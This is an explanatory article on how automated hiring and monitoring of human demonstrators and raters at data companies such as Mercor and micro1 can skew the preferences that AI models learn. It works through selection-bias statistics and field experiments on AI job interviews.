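# How automated screening of demonstrators and raters shapes what AI systems learn

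## Who trains AI systems, how they are chosen, and how models learn from them

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of existing text. It picks up grammar, facts and a wide range of styles, but no consistent way of answering a person. To teach it one, developers have some people write the answers it should give and others judge what it produces. Much of the system's manner, values and skill at particular jobs comes from this second stage. Researchers call the resulting system a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that turns prompts or situations into answers or actions.

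Data companies recruit demonstrators and raters for AI laboratories, and they increasingly use software to choose them. Software may read an applicant's résumé, interview them in a synthetic voice and score the conversation, grade their test, and then log every minute of their work. Each step removes some people. The central question is whether a model behaves differently because software chose the people it learned from, and if so, by how much.

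### Learning from examples and learning from judgments

A user might tell a chatbot that the neighbor's dog barks every night and ask for a note to put through the door.

A *demonstration* is an example of the desired behavior that a person, the *demonstrator*, produces for a model to imitate. Here the demonstrator would write the note, perhaps four friendly sentences that mention the barking, allow that the neighbor may not know about it, and leave a phone number. The training program then goes through the note word by word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the demonstrator's word more likely. It does the same with many thousands of other requests and answers. Engineers call this procedure supervised fine-tuning. The model picks up mostly what the examples share, such as their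 length, their warmth, and whether they volunteer legal advice. According to Kim's *Mercor*, a company profile that Contrary Research updated for investors in February 2026, lawyers may write complete legal analyses, while generalists without special credentials write summaries and ordinary conversation.

Demonstrations also take stranger forms. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine; 科技迷M (2026) published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Some of these workers wrote ideal answers, known in the trade as golden outputs. Others explained step by step how they had reached such an answer, written as a chatbot's internal reasoning, so that a model could imitate the reasoning as well as the result. Lawyers, bankers and consultants played the staff of imaginary firms. One team might produce a hundred or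 more documents about a mining company considering a move into data centers, which another team would then use to set tasks for a model.

In *preference-based training*, people judge outputs and the policy learns from their judgments. Suppose the policy writes two notes to the neighbor. One cites the town's noise rules and sets a one-week deadline, and the other is friendly and suggests a chat. A *rater*, a person who scores or compares a model's outputs, picks the friendly one. Developers collect many such choices and usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output raters would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of new notes, and training makes the policy more likely to write notes that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the choices. Developers can also use ratings on a scale, such as one to seven for helpfulness,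 instead of comparisons.

Demonstrators can teach only what they can produce, whereas raters may recognize a better note than they could write. But raters have to choose among the answers on the screen, so if the model produces two cold notes, they can only mark one as less cold.

Written grading criteria, or *rubrics*, are a newer way of recording judgment. For the note, a rubric might award points for naming the hours of the barking and for giving the neighbor a way to reply, and subtract points for a threat. Another model can apply the rubric to thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, Foody, the chief executive of the data company Mercor, compared this to a professor's scheme for marking essays. He considered such data more valuable than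 plain examples, because a model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from each score. Rubrics can be long. According to Kim, the first version of Mercor's APEX, a set of 200 professional tasks for testing models, had an average of 29 criteria per task, and about 100 experts helped develop it.

Laboratories need rubrics for work that no machine can check by itself. As Dzieza explains, a program can test whether code runs, and models became good at programming partly because they could practice against such tests. No similar test can show whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is right, so laboratories have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes work in their fields good.

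A rubric also concentrates influence, because each criterion applies to every answer that the grading model scores under it. The choice of a rubric's author may therefore matter more than the choice of any single rater, whose eccentric comparisons may be outweighed by those of other raters. Foody gave a commercial version of this point when explaining why Mercor offered poets $150 an hour. A poet teaches the model once, Foody said, and the model applies the lesson for billions of users. Any prejudices the model learned from the poet would reach those users too.

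### The companies and their workforce

Mercor and micro1 both started with software for picking employees and later used the same kind of tool to pick the people models learn from. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with American technology firms. They did this by hand at first, over WhatsApp and in Google Sheets, as Kim recounts, and by the middle of that year they had built an AI interviewer to replace the manual work. An *AI interviewer* is software that questions applicants by voice, video or text and often scores the answers. AI developers then began asking Mercor for professionals who could produce training data, and between 2024 and 2025 the company made supplying them its main business. micro1 followed a similar path, starting with an AI recruiter named Zara and later supplying experts.

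The companies measure the size of their workforces in different units. micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts*, an undated account of its process, gives the number of experts in a pool, while other companies count members of a network or users of a website.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | about 30,000 | professionals working in a given week | Dzieza |
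| micro1 | more than 50,000 | experts in its talent pool | micro1 |
| Scale AI | more than 700,000 | people with college or higher degrees, by the company's claim | Dzieza |
| Surge AI | about 1 million | annotators in its network | Kim |
| Turing | more than 3 million | software developers in its pool | Kim |
| Handshake | 18 million | students and alumni on its job platform | Kim |

Only Mercor's figure counts people at work, and it needs careful interpretation. In October 2025, according to Kim, the company paid its contractors an average of $85 an hour and a total of more than $1.5 million a day. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an article by Lora Kelley for The New York Times reprinted in The Star, reports that the daily total had passed $4 million for 30,000 contractors by August 2026. That is about $133 per contractor per day, or just over an hour and a half of work at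 the earlier average rate, so most of the 30,000 must work part-time or intermittently. The workforce may also have grown without the round number being updated. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), published by Advisor Perspectives, reports that Foody intends to expand the workforce "by many orders of magnitude".

Little is known about who these people are. According to Kim, Mercor's contractors come from more than 45 countries, with the most in India, followed by the United States. Tara Milutis, in bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), lists professionals between jobs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some are journalists, since the companies are in effect looking for people to do editorial work, according to Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might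 replace them*. A weak labor market adds to their number. To explain the supply of educated people who will take such work, Dzieza cites Handshake's August 2025 finding that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26 percent.

Laboratories also switch suppliers. OpenAI and Google left Scale AI after Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025, and Mercor, Surge and others took on much of the work. When a laboratory switches, its new raters have passed different tests, though the laboratory probably didn't choose that change.

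### From application to removal

The *screening funnel* is the sequence of steps, from application to removal for poor work, that determines who supplies training data. Everyone who applies makes up the *applicant pool*, and those who remain after screening are the *selected pool*. The steps vary by company and project, but what companies tell applicants makes the usual order fairly clear.

Recruitment narrows the pool before any program scores applicants. micro1 searches its existing pool first, advertises on job sites if it needs more people, and asks applicants about their country of residence and expected pay. Workers whom Dzieza interviewed had found Mercor through another firm's LinkedIn advertisement or a link in a Facebook group for members of the screenwriters' union. Some advertisements set narrow requirements. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which offered $50 to $60 an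 hour, asked for a recent Apple computer and either master's study or a few years of experience with a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution". Applicants who meet such requirements already differ from the public in wealth and schooling.

Mercor's software then extracts the applicant's experience from the résumé. The company uses this, together with the interview and public data such as a GitHub account, to assess how well the person fits different roles. Mercor's *Apply for a Job* asks for a text-based PDF of one or two pages without images, tables or complex designs, so that the system can read it. Mercor's *Setup Your Profile* recommends including measurable outcomes and writing concisely and professionally. People who apply through LinkedIn get an invitation to continue only if their background matches the role. This screening could put applicants at a disadvantage if they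 have suitable knowledge but present it unconventionally, though Mercor has published nothing that shows how often this happens.

The AI interview comes next. Mercor's *AI Interview*, a guide for applicants, describes an on-camera conversation of about 20 minutes, in English unless the role specifies another language. The software generates questions from the résumé and the job description, transcribes the replies and evaluates them. Some interviews are much shorter, such as the three-minute one listed in the generalist advertisement. Applicants may retake an interview up to three times, and only the latest attempt counts. Mercor advises them to avoid long pauses because the software may interrupt.

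micro1's interview covers three to five skills for five to seven minutes each, so it lasts 15 to 35 minutes. Applicants share their webcam and screen, and a program on their computer checks for cheating. Engineering applicants then do a coding exercise. micro1 offers interviews in any language at any hour and skips topics the applicant has nothing to say about.

Mercor defines the interview as a test of field knowledge and communication skills, but the work that follows is mostly reading and writing. Only data on later performance could show whether quick, confident speakers of English are also careful judges of a chatbot's answers. Some field experiments on automated interviews have tried to answer this kind of question for other jobs.

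Both companies present the procedure as fair. micro1 argues that it lets people show skills that their résumés leave out, and Mercor states that age, gender and ethnicity "are never part of the evaluation". Even if these traits are excluded, groups could pass at different rates, because a system that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still respond to accent, pauses, or the name of a university.

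Some applicants also drop out before the interview leads to a decision, which statisticians call *attrition*. Katya, a content marketer in Dzieza's feature, closed the tab when Mercor first asked her to turn on her camera and talk to an AI named Melvin, because she thought it was a scam. She came back some weeks later, still unemployed and urgently needing a new place to live, and found the conversation odd but fairly pleasant. Need overcame her distrust, and if that is common, people who badly want the income will make up a larger share of those who complete automated interviews than of those who first looked at the advertisement.

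Skill tests follow or replace the interview. Mercor's *Assessments* describes forms, interviews and task-based tests, most of which applicants can submit only once. The scoring and weighting of the same test may vary by role. Passing a test can make a person eligible for every role that uses it, including roles they didn't apply for. This saves applicants time, but a test that wrongly rejects a certain kind of expert keeps them out of every project that uses it. micro1 has applicants complete an annotation exercise that software scores. AfterQuery's *Assessments* describes tests that resemble real project work, after which applicants wait for a match without being told explicitly that they passed. Some developers add an *agreement screen*, which admits or keeps people according to how often their judgments match those of researchers, an answer key or the majority. OpenAI used one in choosing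 raters for its 2022 InstructGPT model.

Mercor may then offer a paid trial, which usually takes four to six hours, according to Mercor's *Work Trials*. The project leader reviews the result. The company pays each person for only one trial, so applicants with several offers have reason to choose carefully. Before regular work starts, contractors go through an identity check and a background check, complete tax forms and set up a payment account. Any of these steps can exclude someone who has passed every skills test.

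Screening continues after the work begins. At Mercor, a program called Insightful records hours to the second and monitors activity on the contractor's computer. A screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Chris said that when he stopped typing for a few minutes, a prompt appeared to check whether he was still working. Time that the program classed as unproductive could be deducted from his pay. The company says it needs such software to keep accurate records and to catch people who use AI. All the data companies forbid using AI, because they sell verified human expertise and because models trained on the output of other models tend to deteriorate.

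Models are also used to check the experts. Foody described a process in which experts write a rubric, a model assesses the work itself, and the difference between the two helps identify experts who are tired or making little effort. This presumably catches real carelessness, but it could also flag a careful expert who sees something the model misses. Foody gave no figures for either.

The pressure distorts what the monitoring measures. Chris began reading instructions with the timer off so that his recorded work would look faster, and when he ran over the limit, he finished the task unpaid. For a retail specialist, the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked two chatbots how to make her prompt harder, and had another rewrite it whenever it sounded machine-written. In her case, a rule meant to keep people productive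 encouraged the practice that the monitoring was supposed to prevent. Nobody outside the companies can say how common this is, because people who do it have good reason to hide it.

Mercor lists policy violations and performance among the reasons people leave projects. Workers told Dzieza that as a project went on, demands typically grew, time and pay shrank, and newcomers replaced those who could not keep up. Some tasks arrived with half an hour's notice and went to whoever answered first, which favors people who are free at the right time but may not be the best judges. People also lose projects for reasons unrelated to them. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced some days later that it was over. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes, in an account that Longreads excerpts, that she lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April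 2026.

### How much of this software decides

Mercor tells applicants that its AI interview is the "standard and only method for screening candidates", which implies that no human interviews them. People still take part in the rest of the process. Human reviewers may look at assessments, a project leader reads the trial, and hiring managers can make what Mercor calls instant offers to people its matching system has marked as qualified based on earlier results. The company also pays contractors to judge how well its interviews and matching perform. Mercor says their feedback improves the models and is never used in hiring decisions. At micro1, human recruiters read a report that software compiles from the interview and exercises.

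At both firms, software gathers and ranks the evidence, and people make some of the later decisions. If recruiters read only the highest-ranked reports, the software has in practice rejected everyone else. Neither company publishes the share of applicants who are rejected without human review.

The scoring rules are not public either. Mercor does not give applicants interview transcripts or specific reasons for rejection, and its support staff do not disclose scores. Workers described a similar lack of transparency after they were hired. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza writes of "each platform's unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

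Pass rates are also missing, and they cannot be calculated from published totals. Kim reports that by February 2025 Mercor had evaluated more than 468,000 applicants and held more than 100,000 interviews, and that by October it had over 30,000 active contractors. The ratio of contractors to applicants, about 6 percent, is not a pass rate because the dates differ, the 468,000 include people whom Mercor assessed for other companies' personnel departments, and some who passed may have found no work. If these figures are right, most of the applicants never completed an interview, and there is no way to tell whether they were rejected at the résumé stage or gave up.

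The largest gap in the evidence is the makeup of the applicant and selected pools. No data company named here has published the age, education, nationality or opinions of its applicants alongside those of the people it selected. Workers could not compile this comparison themselves, because projects run under code names, managers call the customer only "the client", and confidentiality agreements stop contractors from telling even colleagues which client they have identified.

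### An earlier software screen: Mechanical Turk Masters

Amazon was using software to screen the people who label data well before AI interviews existed. In 2005 it opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay workers small amounts to do small tasks, such as labeling a photograph, and researchers came to rely on it for labeled data. Customers approve or reject each finished task, and they can restrict a task to workers whose approval rate exceeds a chosen level.

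In 2011 Amazon added a status called Masters for workers who had succeeded across many tasks and many customers. Workers could not apply or test for it. According to Amazon, software analyzed performance to select Masters and kept monitoring them, and those who fell short could lose the status. Customers paid an extra fee to reach this group. Amazon did not publish the formula or the thresholds, and it is unknown whether its staff reviewed individual cases.

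Masters status was based on people's past work, whereas an AI interview tries to predict how they will do future work. A record of approvals is more direct evidence of how someone does the job, but it mainly shows whether earlier customers were satisfied, and it shuts out newcomers. Mercor's instant offers are somewhat similar to Masters status because they draw on a person's earlier interviews and assessments.

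### The people, their instructions and the material

Training data depends partly on who the raters and demonstrators are, but this influence is easy to confuse with that of the instructions they receive and the material they see. Suppose a model writes stiff, formal notes about barking dogs. The raters may like formality. They may prefer a friendly tone but follow guidelines that require them to reward "professional" language. Or the model may have produced only formal drafts for them to rate. The trained model would look the same in all three cases, but choosing different raters would help only in the first.

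Katya's second assignment at Mercor involved all three influences. She rated real conversations with a chatbot, many of which seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. The criteria included whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The learners' own sense of a suitable tone would affect the ratings only to the extent that the raters shared it or the criteria described it.

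If the system was meant to suit those learners, they were its *target population*, the people whose values or skills a trained system should reflect. The *selection effect* is the difference between the selected pool and the target population caused by how people were chosen. It therefore depends on who the target is, which the screening company may not decide. Asked whether models should write the poems that most readers like or the ones that experts admire, Foody said that Mercor generally had the products' heaviest users in mind and that the laboratories' researchers and product leaders decided the balance. A group of poets who are well chosen for one product can therefore be badly chosen for another. Foody also wanted experts to agree to some extent but not too much, so that unusual cases would surface.

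Instructions to raters can reduce a selection effect or hide it. Two raters with different manners will often disagree about which note to a neighbor about barking is better, but agree about whether a note mentions the hours of the barking. If the rubric covers only the hours, less of their disagreement enters the data. But the selection effect may persist in the rubric itself, because the person who decided that the hours mattered and warmth did not was also screened.

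The material that contractors work on is also selected. Laboratories sometimes ask only for problems that their current model gets wrong, so contractors spend hours looking for its weak points, and people who are good at finding them stay on the project. The tasks in the data then depend on that model's failures as well as on the contractors' knowledge. To isolate the effect of screening, an experiment has to give differently selected people the same instructions and material. A data company's ordinary records are not enough, because the people, instructions and material all change from one project to the next.

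## The statistics of learning from a selected group

Even without such an experiment, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how much a screen shifts a pool's average opinion, given the share of people who pass, the correlation between passing and opinion, and how much people's opinions vary.

### From a pass rate to a shifted average

Suppose four applicants rate how much they prefer warmth to formality in a note to a neighbor, and their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, for an average of 2.5. If a screen passes only the applicants who scored 2 and 4, the average rises to 3. The screen has shifted the pool half a point toward warmth, regardless of what its designers meant it to test.

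The same calculation works for any number of people. Let G be a person's score on the trait, let R be 1 for people who pass and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share who pass. Rejected applicants add nothing to the average of R × G, so dividing that average by f gives the mean of the selected pool. Subtracting the mean of all applicants leaves:

selected mean − applicant mean = (mean of R × G − f × mean of G) / f = Cov(R, G) / f

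The expression in parentheses is the covariance of selection with the trait. It is positive if high scorers pass more often than low scorers. In the example, the mean of R × G is 6/4, or 1.5, and f times the mean of G is 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25. The covariance is the difference, 0.25, and dividing it by the pass rate of 0.5 gives the half-point shift.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the covariance into parts that are easier to interpret. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f then gives:

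selected mean − applicant mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between passing and the trait, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait among applicants. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and treats it as a measure of data quality. The middle term is zero if everyone passes, and the last term is zero if everyone agrees, in which case a single rater is enough.

The formula is exact for any distribution of people's scores. It assumes that the scores reflect what people really think, so it does not cover how guidelines affect their ratings.

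Nobody can calculate ρ from the selected pool alone, because everyone in it has passed. A data company would have to know something about the applicants it turned away.

The formula also works with the target population in place of the applicants. It then gives the whole selection effect, including the effects of who heard about the job and who applied. In that case f can be extremely small, so even a tiny correlation can matter. If a pool of 30,000 raters is supposed to represent 260 million adults, a correlation of 0.005 shifts the pool's average by almost half a standard deviation.

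### Why more data from the same pool does not help

The formula does not include the number of judgments. A company could have each rater compare twice as many notes without changing ρ, f or σ. The error it gives would also stay the same if the company recruited twice as many applicants and passed the same share of them by the same rule. Random error would shrink in both cases, so the company would become more confident in the wrong average. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

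Meng measures the damage by the size of the random sample that would be just as accurate, which is roughly f/((1 − f)ρ²). With a correlation ρ of 0.05, data from half of a country's voters (f = 0.5) are only as accurate as a random sample of 400. Using a survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

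Official counts made it possible to test the accuracy of COVID-19 vaccination surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. By mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, while a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April the Facebook survey had been less accurate than a random sample of 10 people would typically be. Part of the error arose because the survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points and did not adjust for education.

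*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, argues that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. This is right in principle, and it applies to raters too. A pool of raters with a constant bias toward formality could still detect that a new model writes warmer notes than the old one. But this works only if the bias stays constant, and in the Facebook survey it grew from a few points in January to 17 in May.

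Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, studied this question in model training. They started with real judgments of whether tweets were offensive and simulated two equally common kinds of people, one quicker to take offense than the other. A balanced dataset had six labels of each kind per tweet. They made one unbalanced dataset by deleting three of the easily offended group's labels per tweet, and a second by then adding three from the other group to bring the total back to twelve. Models trained on either unbalanced set were worse than the balanced model at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive. Restoring the number of labels did not fix the error, because the added labels came from the group that was already overrepresented. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly concludes that, for data that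 accumulate passively in social systems, collecting more is a very inefficient remedy for poor sampling.

### A screen with a weak link to a value

Suppose an AI interviewer passes the top 10 percent of applicants, and its scores have a correlation of 0.2 with how much applicants value formality. This correlation is weak, accounting for only 4 percent of the variation in how much they value it. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the applicants who pass have an average score 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 0.2 gives a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations in how much they value formality. About 64 percent of those who pass value formality more than the median applicant does, compared with half of all applicants.

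Meng's formula gives the same result, but it uses the correlation between formality and *passing*. This is only about 0.117 because a pass mark discards the differences between scores. With f at 0.1, the middle term is 3, and 3 × 0.117 is 0.35. No matter how many raters the company hires this way, their average is no better a guide to the applicants' views on formality than the average of about eight randomly chosen applicants.

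Stricter screens cause larger shifts. Each entry below is the change in the pool's average value, in standard deviations, under the same assumptions.

| Share who pass | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |

These are illustrations, since no data company has published such a correlation for its own interview. They show that a company would need to rule out even small correlations before it could call a strict screen neutral.

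### Two groups with different pass rates

If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to become raters, and 300 from the first group and 200 from the second pass, the selected pool is 60 percent from the first group and 40 percent from the second. The *impact ratio*, which is a group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest pass rate, is 20/30, or 0.67, for the second group. If a second screening step has the same pass rates, the split becomes 69 to 31.

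US regulators use the impact ratio to look for employment discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examines 4.2 million applications that passed through the hiring software of pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. However, about 11 percent of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A data company could likewise have a balanced workforce overall but a lopsided one on the project that trains a particular model.

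An impact ratio measures how a screen treats groups, but it is a poor guide to what the selected pool thinks. Suppose that 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second prefer the friendly note about the barking dog, making 60 percent of all applicants. In the 60/40 pool, 62 percent prefer it, so a screen that clearly fails the four-fifths rule has raised the share by only two points. Another screen might pass 30 percent of the people who prefer the friendly note and 15 percent of the rest, regardless of group. Its impact ratio of 0.88 would satisfy the rule, but 75 percent of its pool would prefer the friendly note.

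### Traits that nobody recorded

Researchers' ability to undo a shift depends largely on having a record of the traits that caused it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports that in 2022 researchers at Anthropic hired mainly Mechanical Turk Masters in the United States and picked the most prolific. More than 70 percent of the raters had a degree.

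Suppose graduates like longer answers than other people do. The researchers know who has a degree, so they can give the judgments of non-graduates more weight. This works if the non-graduates in the pool have the same tastes as non-graduates elsewhere. But prolific workers may also be fast readers who like short answers, and nobody recorded their reading speed. If so, the non-graduates in the pool are unusual too, and giving them more weight does not remove the error.

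Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) treats selection bias as a missing-variable problem. Suppose a screen favors degrees but also rewards confidence, which nobody records. People who pass without a degree are probably very confident, while graduates can pass with less confidence. Education and confidence are therefore linked among those who pass, and a simple analysis will attribute some of the effect of confidence to education. Heckman estimated each person's chance of selection, used it to calculate the missing term, and added that term to an ordinary regression. This method requires data on people who were not selected, and its standard form assumes normally distributed errors.

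This problem could be easier to handle with software than with human recruiters. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people may base decisions on things they never write down, but developers usually know exactly what information an AI system received. They can also run the system again. Bommasani and colleagues reran the pymetrics models to score applicants for jobs they had never applied for. However, such records stay with the company that runs the screen, and they don't show why someone left before the interview began.

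Human screeners do not always act on useful information that the data misses. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a large firm that randomly assigned applicants to résumé screeners, some stricter than others. The applicants picked by stricter screeners did no better later in the hiring process, which suggests that those screeners were not good at spotting talent the data missed.

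### Choosing people on two traits at once

Selection can also change how traits relate to each other. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, warn that researchers often accept that selection distorts averages but assume that it leaves these relationships largely intact. A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence, and looking only at people with one value of it can create a link between those two. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give the example of a school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities may be almost unrelated among children in general but strongly related among the school's pupils.

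A data company might add an applicant's score for fluent speech to their score on a subject test and hire the top fifth. Someone who speaks haltingly then needs an excellent test score to be hired, while a very fluent speaker can get in with a mediocre one. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants under a similar rule. The correlation between the two scores was 0.01 among all applicants and −0.71 among the fifth who were selected.

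In that company's data, the most fluent raters would make the most factual mistakes, even though fluency and knowledge are unrelated among applicants. A manager might conclude that fluency harms judgment and start favoring hesitant speakers, but this would achieve nothing. If the same people wrote demonstrations, the most fluent answers would contain the most errors, and a model that imitated them could learn to write answers that are polished but inaccurate.

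The direction of the bias depends on how the two traits combine. Adding scores usually produces a negative link, as it does here. According to Griffith and colleagues, no link appears if each trait multiplies a person's chance of selection by its own factor, and the link is positive if the traits reinforce each other more strongly than that. In data from a COVID-19 symptom app, people who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report an infection, but among users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective.

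### Judging a test by the people who passed it

A company may want to know whether its interview score predicts how well people rate, but it has ratings only from the people it hired. Their interview scores are all high and close together, so the small differences between them can predict little about how well these people rate. Psychologists call this *range restriction*.

In the example of the screen that passes the top 10 percent, the spread of scores among those who pass is only 41 percent of the spread among applicants. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is that ratio of spreads, the correlation among those hired is:

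ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.5 between the interview and the quality of later work would therefore fall to 0.23, and a manager who saw only the lower figure might scrap a useful interview. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar drop when selection used two scores. In their simulation, the test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted.

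Range restriction also hides side effects. The correlation of 0.2 between the interview score and a taste for formality would shrink to 0.08 among the hired raters, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a group of 100. A company that looked for the correlation among its own raters would probably find nothing, even though its screen had moved their average taste for formality by a third of a standard deviation.

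Correcting for range restriction can cause errors of its own. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that psychologists overcorrected for decades. About 80 percent of the studies they reviewed had tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired by some other method, so their scores were not very restricted. Earlier researchers still applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants. With more cautious corrections and some newer data, the estimated correlation with job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for structured interviews, which follow a fixed plan, and from 0.38 to 0.19 for unstructured ones. These figures are for conventional interviews, as the researchers had no comparable body of evidence for newer methods such as automated scoring of video interviews.

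### No outcomes for rejected applicants

A company never finds out how rejected applicants would have done, and range restriction is one consequence. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this gap and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person.

The gap is one-sided, as D'Amour learned while advising a small lender. The repayment record showed whether a human officer had been right to approve a loan that an AI system would have refused, but there was no record for loans that the officer had refused and the system would have approved.

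The same thing happens when a data company compares a new AI interviewer with its old one. Suppose the new interviewer would pass 1,000 past applicants. The old one passed 700 of them, and 560 of those did good work. Nobody knows how the other 300 would have done, so the new interviewer's success rate could be anywhere from 56 percent, if they all would have done badly, to 86 percent, if they all would have done well. Only new information or an extra assumption can narrow that range. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes assuming that when human decision-makers consistently agree about a kind of case, they are probably right. This may be reasonable for some medical decisions, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that every recruiter shares the same prejudice.

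A more direct solution is to admit some people who fail the screening. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study in which learner drivers who failed the theory test took the practical test anyway, so the researchers could see how well the theory test predicted driving.

Missing outcomes can also make a screen repeat its earlier choices. Li and colleagues trained one model to pick the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and another that gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were less certain. By their main estimate, the hiring rate was 10 percent among applicants the firm's recruiters chose to interview, 32 percent among the first model's choices and 27 percent among the second's. But Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of the recruiters' choices, 4.2 percent of the first model's and 24.3 percent of the second's. Because the first model gave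 no extra credit to unfamiliar applicants, it had little opportunity to learn that some of them were good. Being hired meant receiving and accepting an offer from the firm, so the comparison relies partly on the firm's own judgment.

For raters, the missing outcomes include opinions as well as performance. A company that rejects an applicant never learns which of the two notes that person would have preferred, and there may be no correct answer to check other raters' choices against.

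### When selection does no harm

Screening is often meant to select for a skill. If the target is expert tax advice, a pool that knows far more about tax than the public is an improvement, and the concern is which other traits the screen selects for. Selection also does no harm when it is unrelated to the judgment being made. For example, requiring a MacBook should not affect how well raters check whether a note gives the hours of the barking.

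A model can learn the right rule even from an unusual group if the selection depends only on information the model also receives. Suppose a company collects far too many demonstrations about contracts and too few about divorce. The topic is visible in each prompt, so the model can still learn to handle each, although it gets less practice with divorce. But a reward model usually receives only the text and no information about the raters, so if a preference for formality came mostly from graduates, the model can't learn that.

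Selection can even help prediction if the model is used on people selected in the same way. Griffith and colleagues note that a model trained on people who took COVID-19 tests in London should work in the North East of England if people there get tested for the same reasons. It will do worse at predicting infection in the whole population. Similarly, a reward model may predict the ratings of the company's next batch of raters very well but predict the public's poorly. Testing it on new raters who passed the same screen will not reveal this error.

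Finally, a shift in opinion may be too small to change which answer wins. If the share of raters who prefer the friendly note rises from 60 to 62 percent, the friendly note still wins. This is probably why, in the simulation by Eckman and colleagues, the unbalanced pools hardly affected how often the models gave the right yes-or-no answer about offensive tweets, even though the predicted percentages got worse. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the unbalanced pools did not clearly worsen the percentages either. The balanced pool had a clearer advantage on tweets that divided people almost evenly.

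*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out, however, that majority voting discards minority views, so even a random sample of raters can produce labels that misrepresent the population. If 40 percent of people prefer the formal note and a developer keeps only the majority's choice, the training data will contain no record of their preference.

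## What field experiments show about automated interviews

Data companies have not published how their AI interviewers change the pool of people they hire, but economists have tested similar interviews on applicants for other jobs. Three research teams randomly assigned real applicants to automated interviews or to an alternative. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups come from the procedure or from chance, not from the kind of person who agrees to an automated interview.

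### The interviews and their alternatives

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, a voice agent named Anna interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose either. The recruiters and the agent followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and a full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

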